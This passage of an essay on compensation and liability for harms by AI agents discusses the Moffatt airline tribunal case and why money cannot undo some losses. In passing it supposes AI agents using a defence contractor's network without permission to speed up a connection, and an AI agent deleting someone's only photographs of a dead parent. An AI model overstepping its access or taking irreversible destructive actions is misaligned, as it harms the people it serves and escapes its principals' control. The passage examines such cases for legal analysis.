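Compensation can also arrive too late. Moffatt bought the tickets in November 2022 and won the case in February 2024. The tribunal added C$36.14 in interest for the wait, but nothing for months of emails with the airline. A person who needs their savings for next month's rent may be evicted before a court returns the money.

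Money can't undo some losses. A refund for a flight booked on the wrong date doesn't let a passenger attend a funeral they missed, and payment for a leaked medical record doesn't make it private again. Insurance can't transfer a criminal conviction to someone else either. Arbel and colleagues imagine the FBI visiting a man whose AI agents used a defence contractor's network without permission while trying to speed up his internet connection.

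People may not want insurance against losses that money can't repair. Suppose an AI agent deletes someone's only photographs of a dead parent. A $10,000 payment wouldn't restore the photographs, and the loss doesn't leave the person needing more money than before, so they might sensibly decide not to insure against it. But a law requiring the agent's provider to pay $10,000 would still give it a reason to keep backups, which the owner would value much more than the payment.
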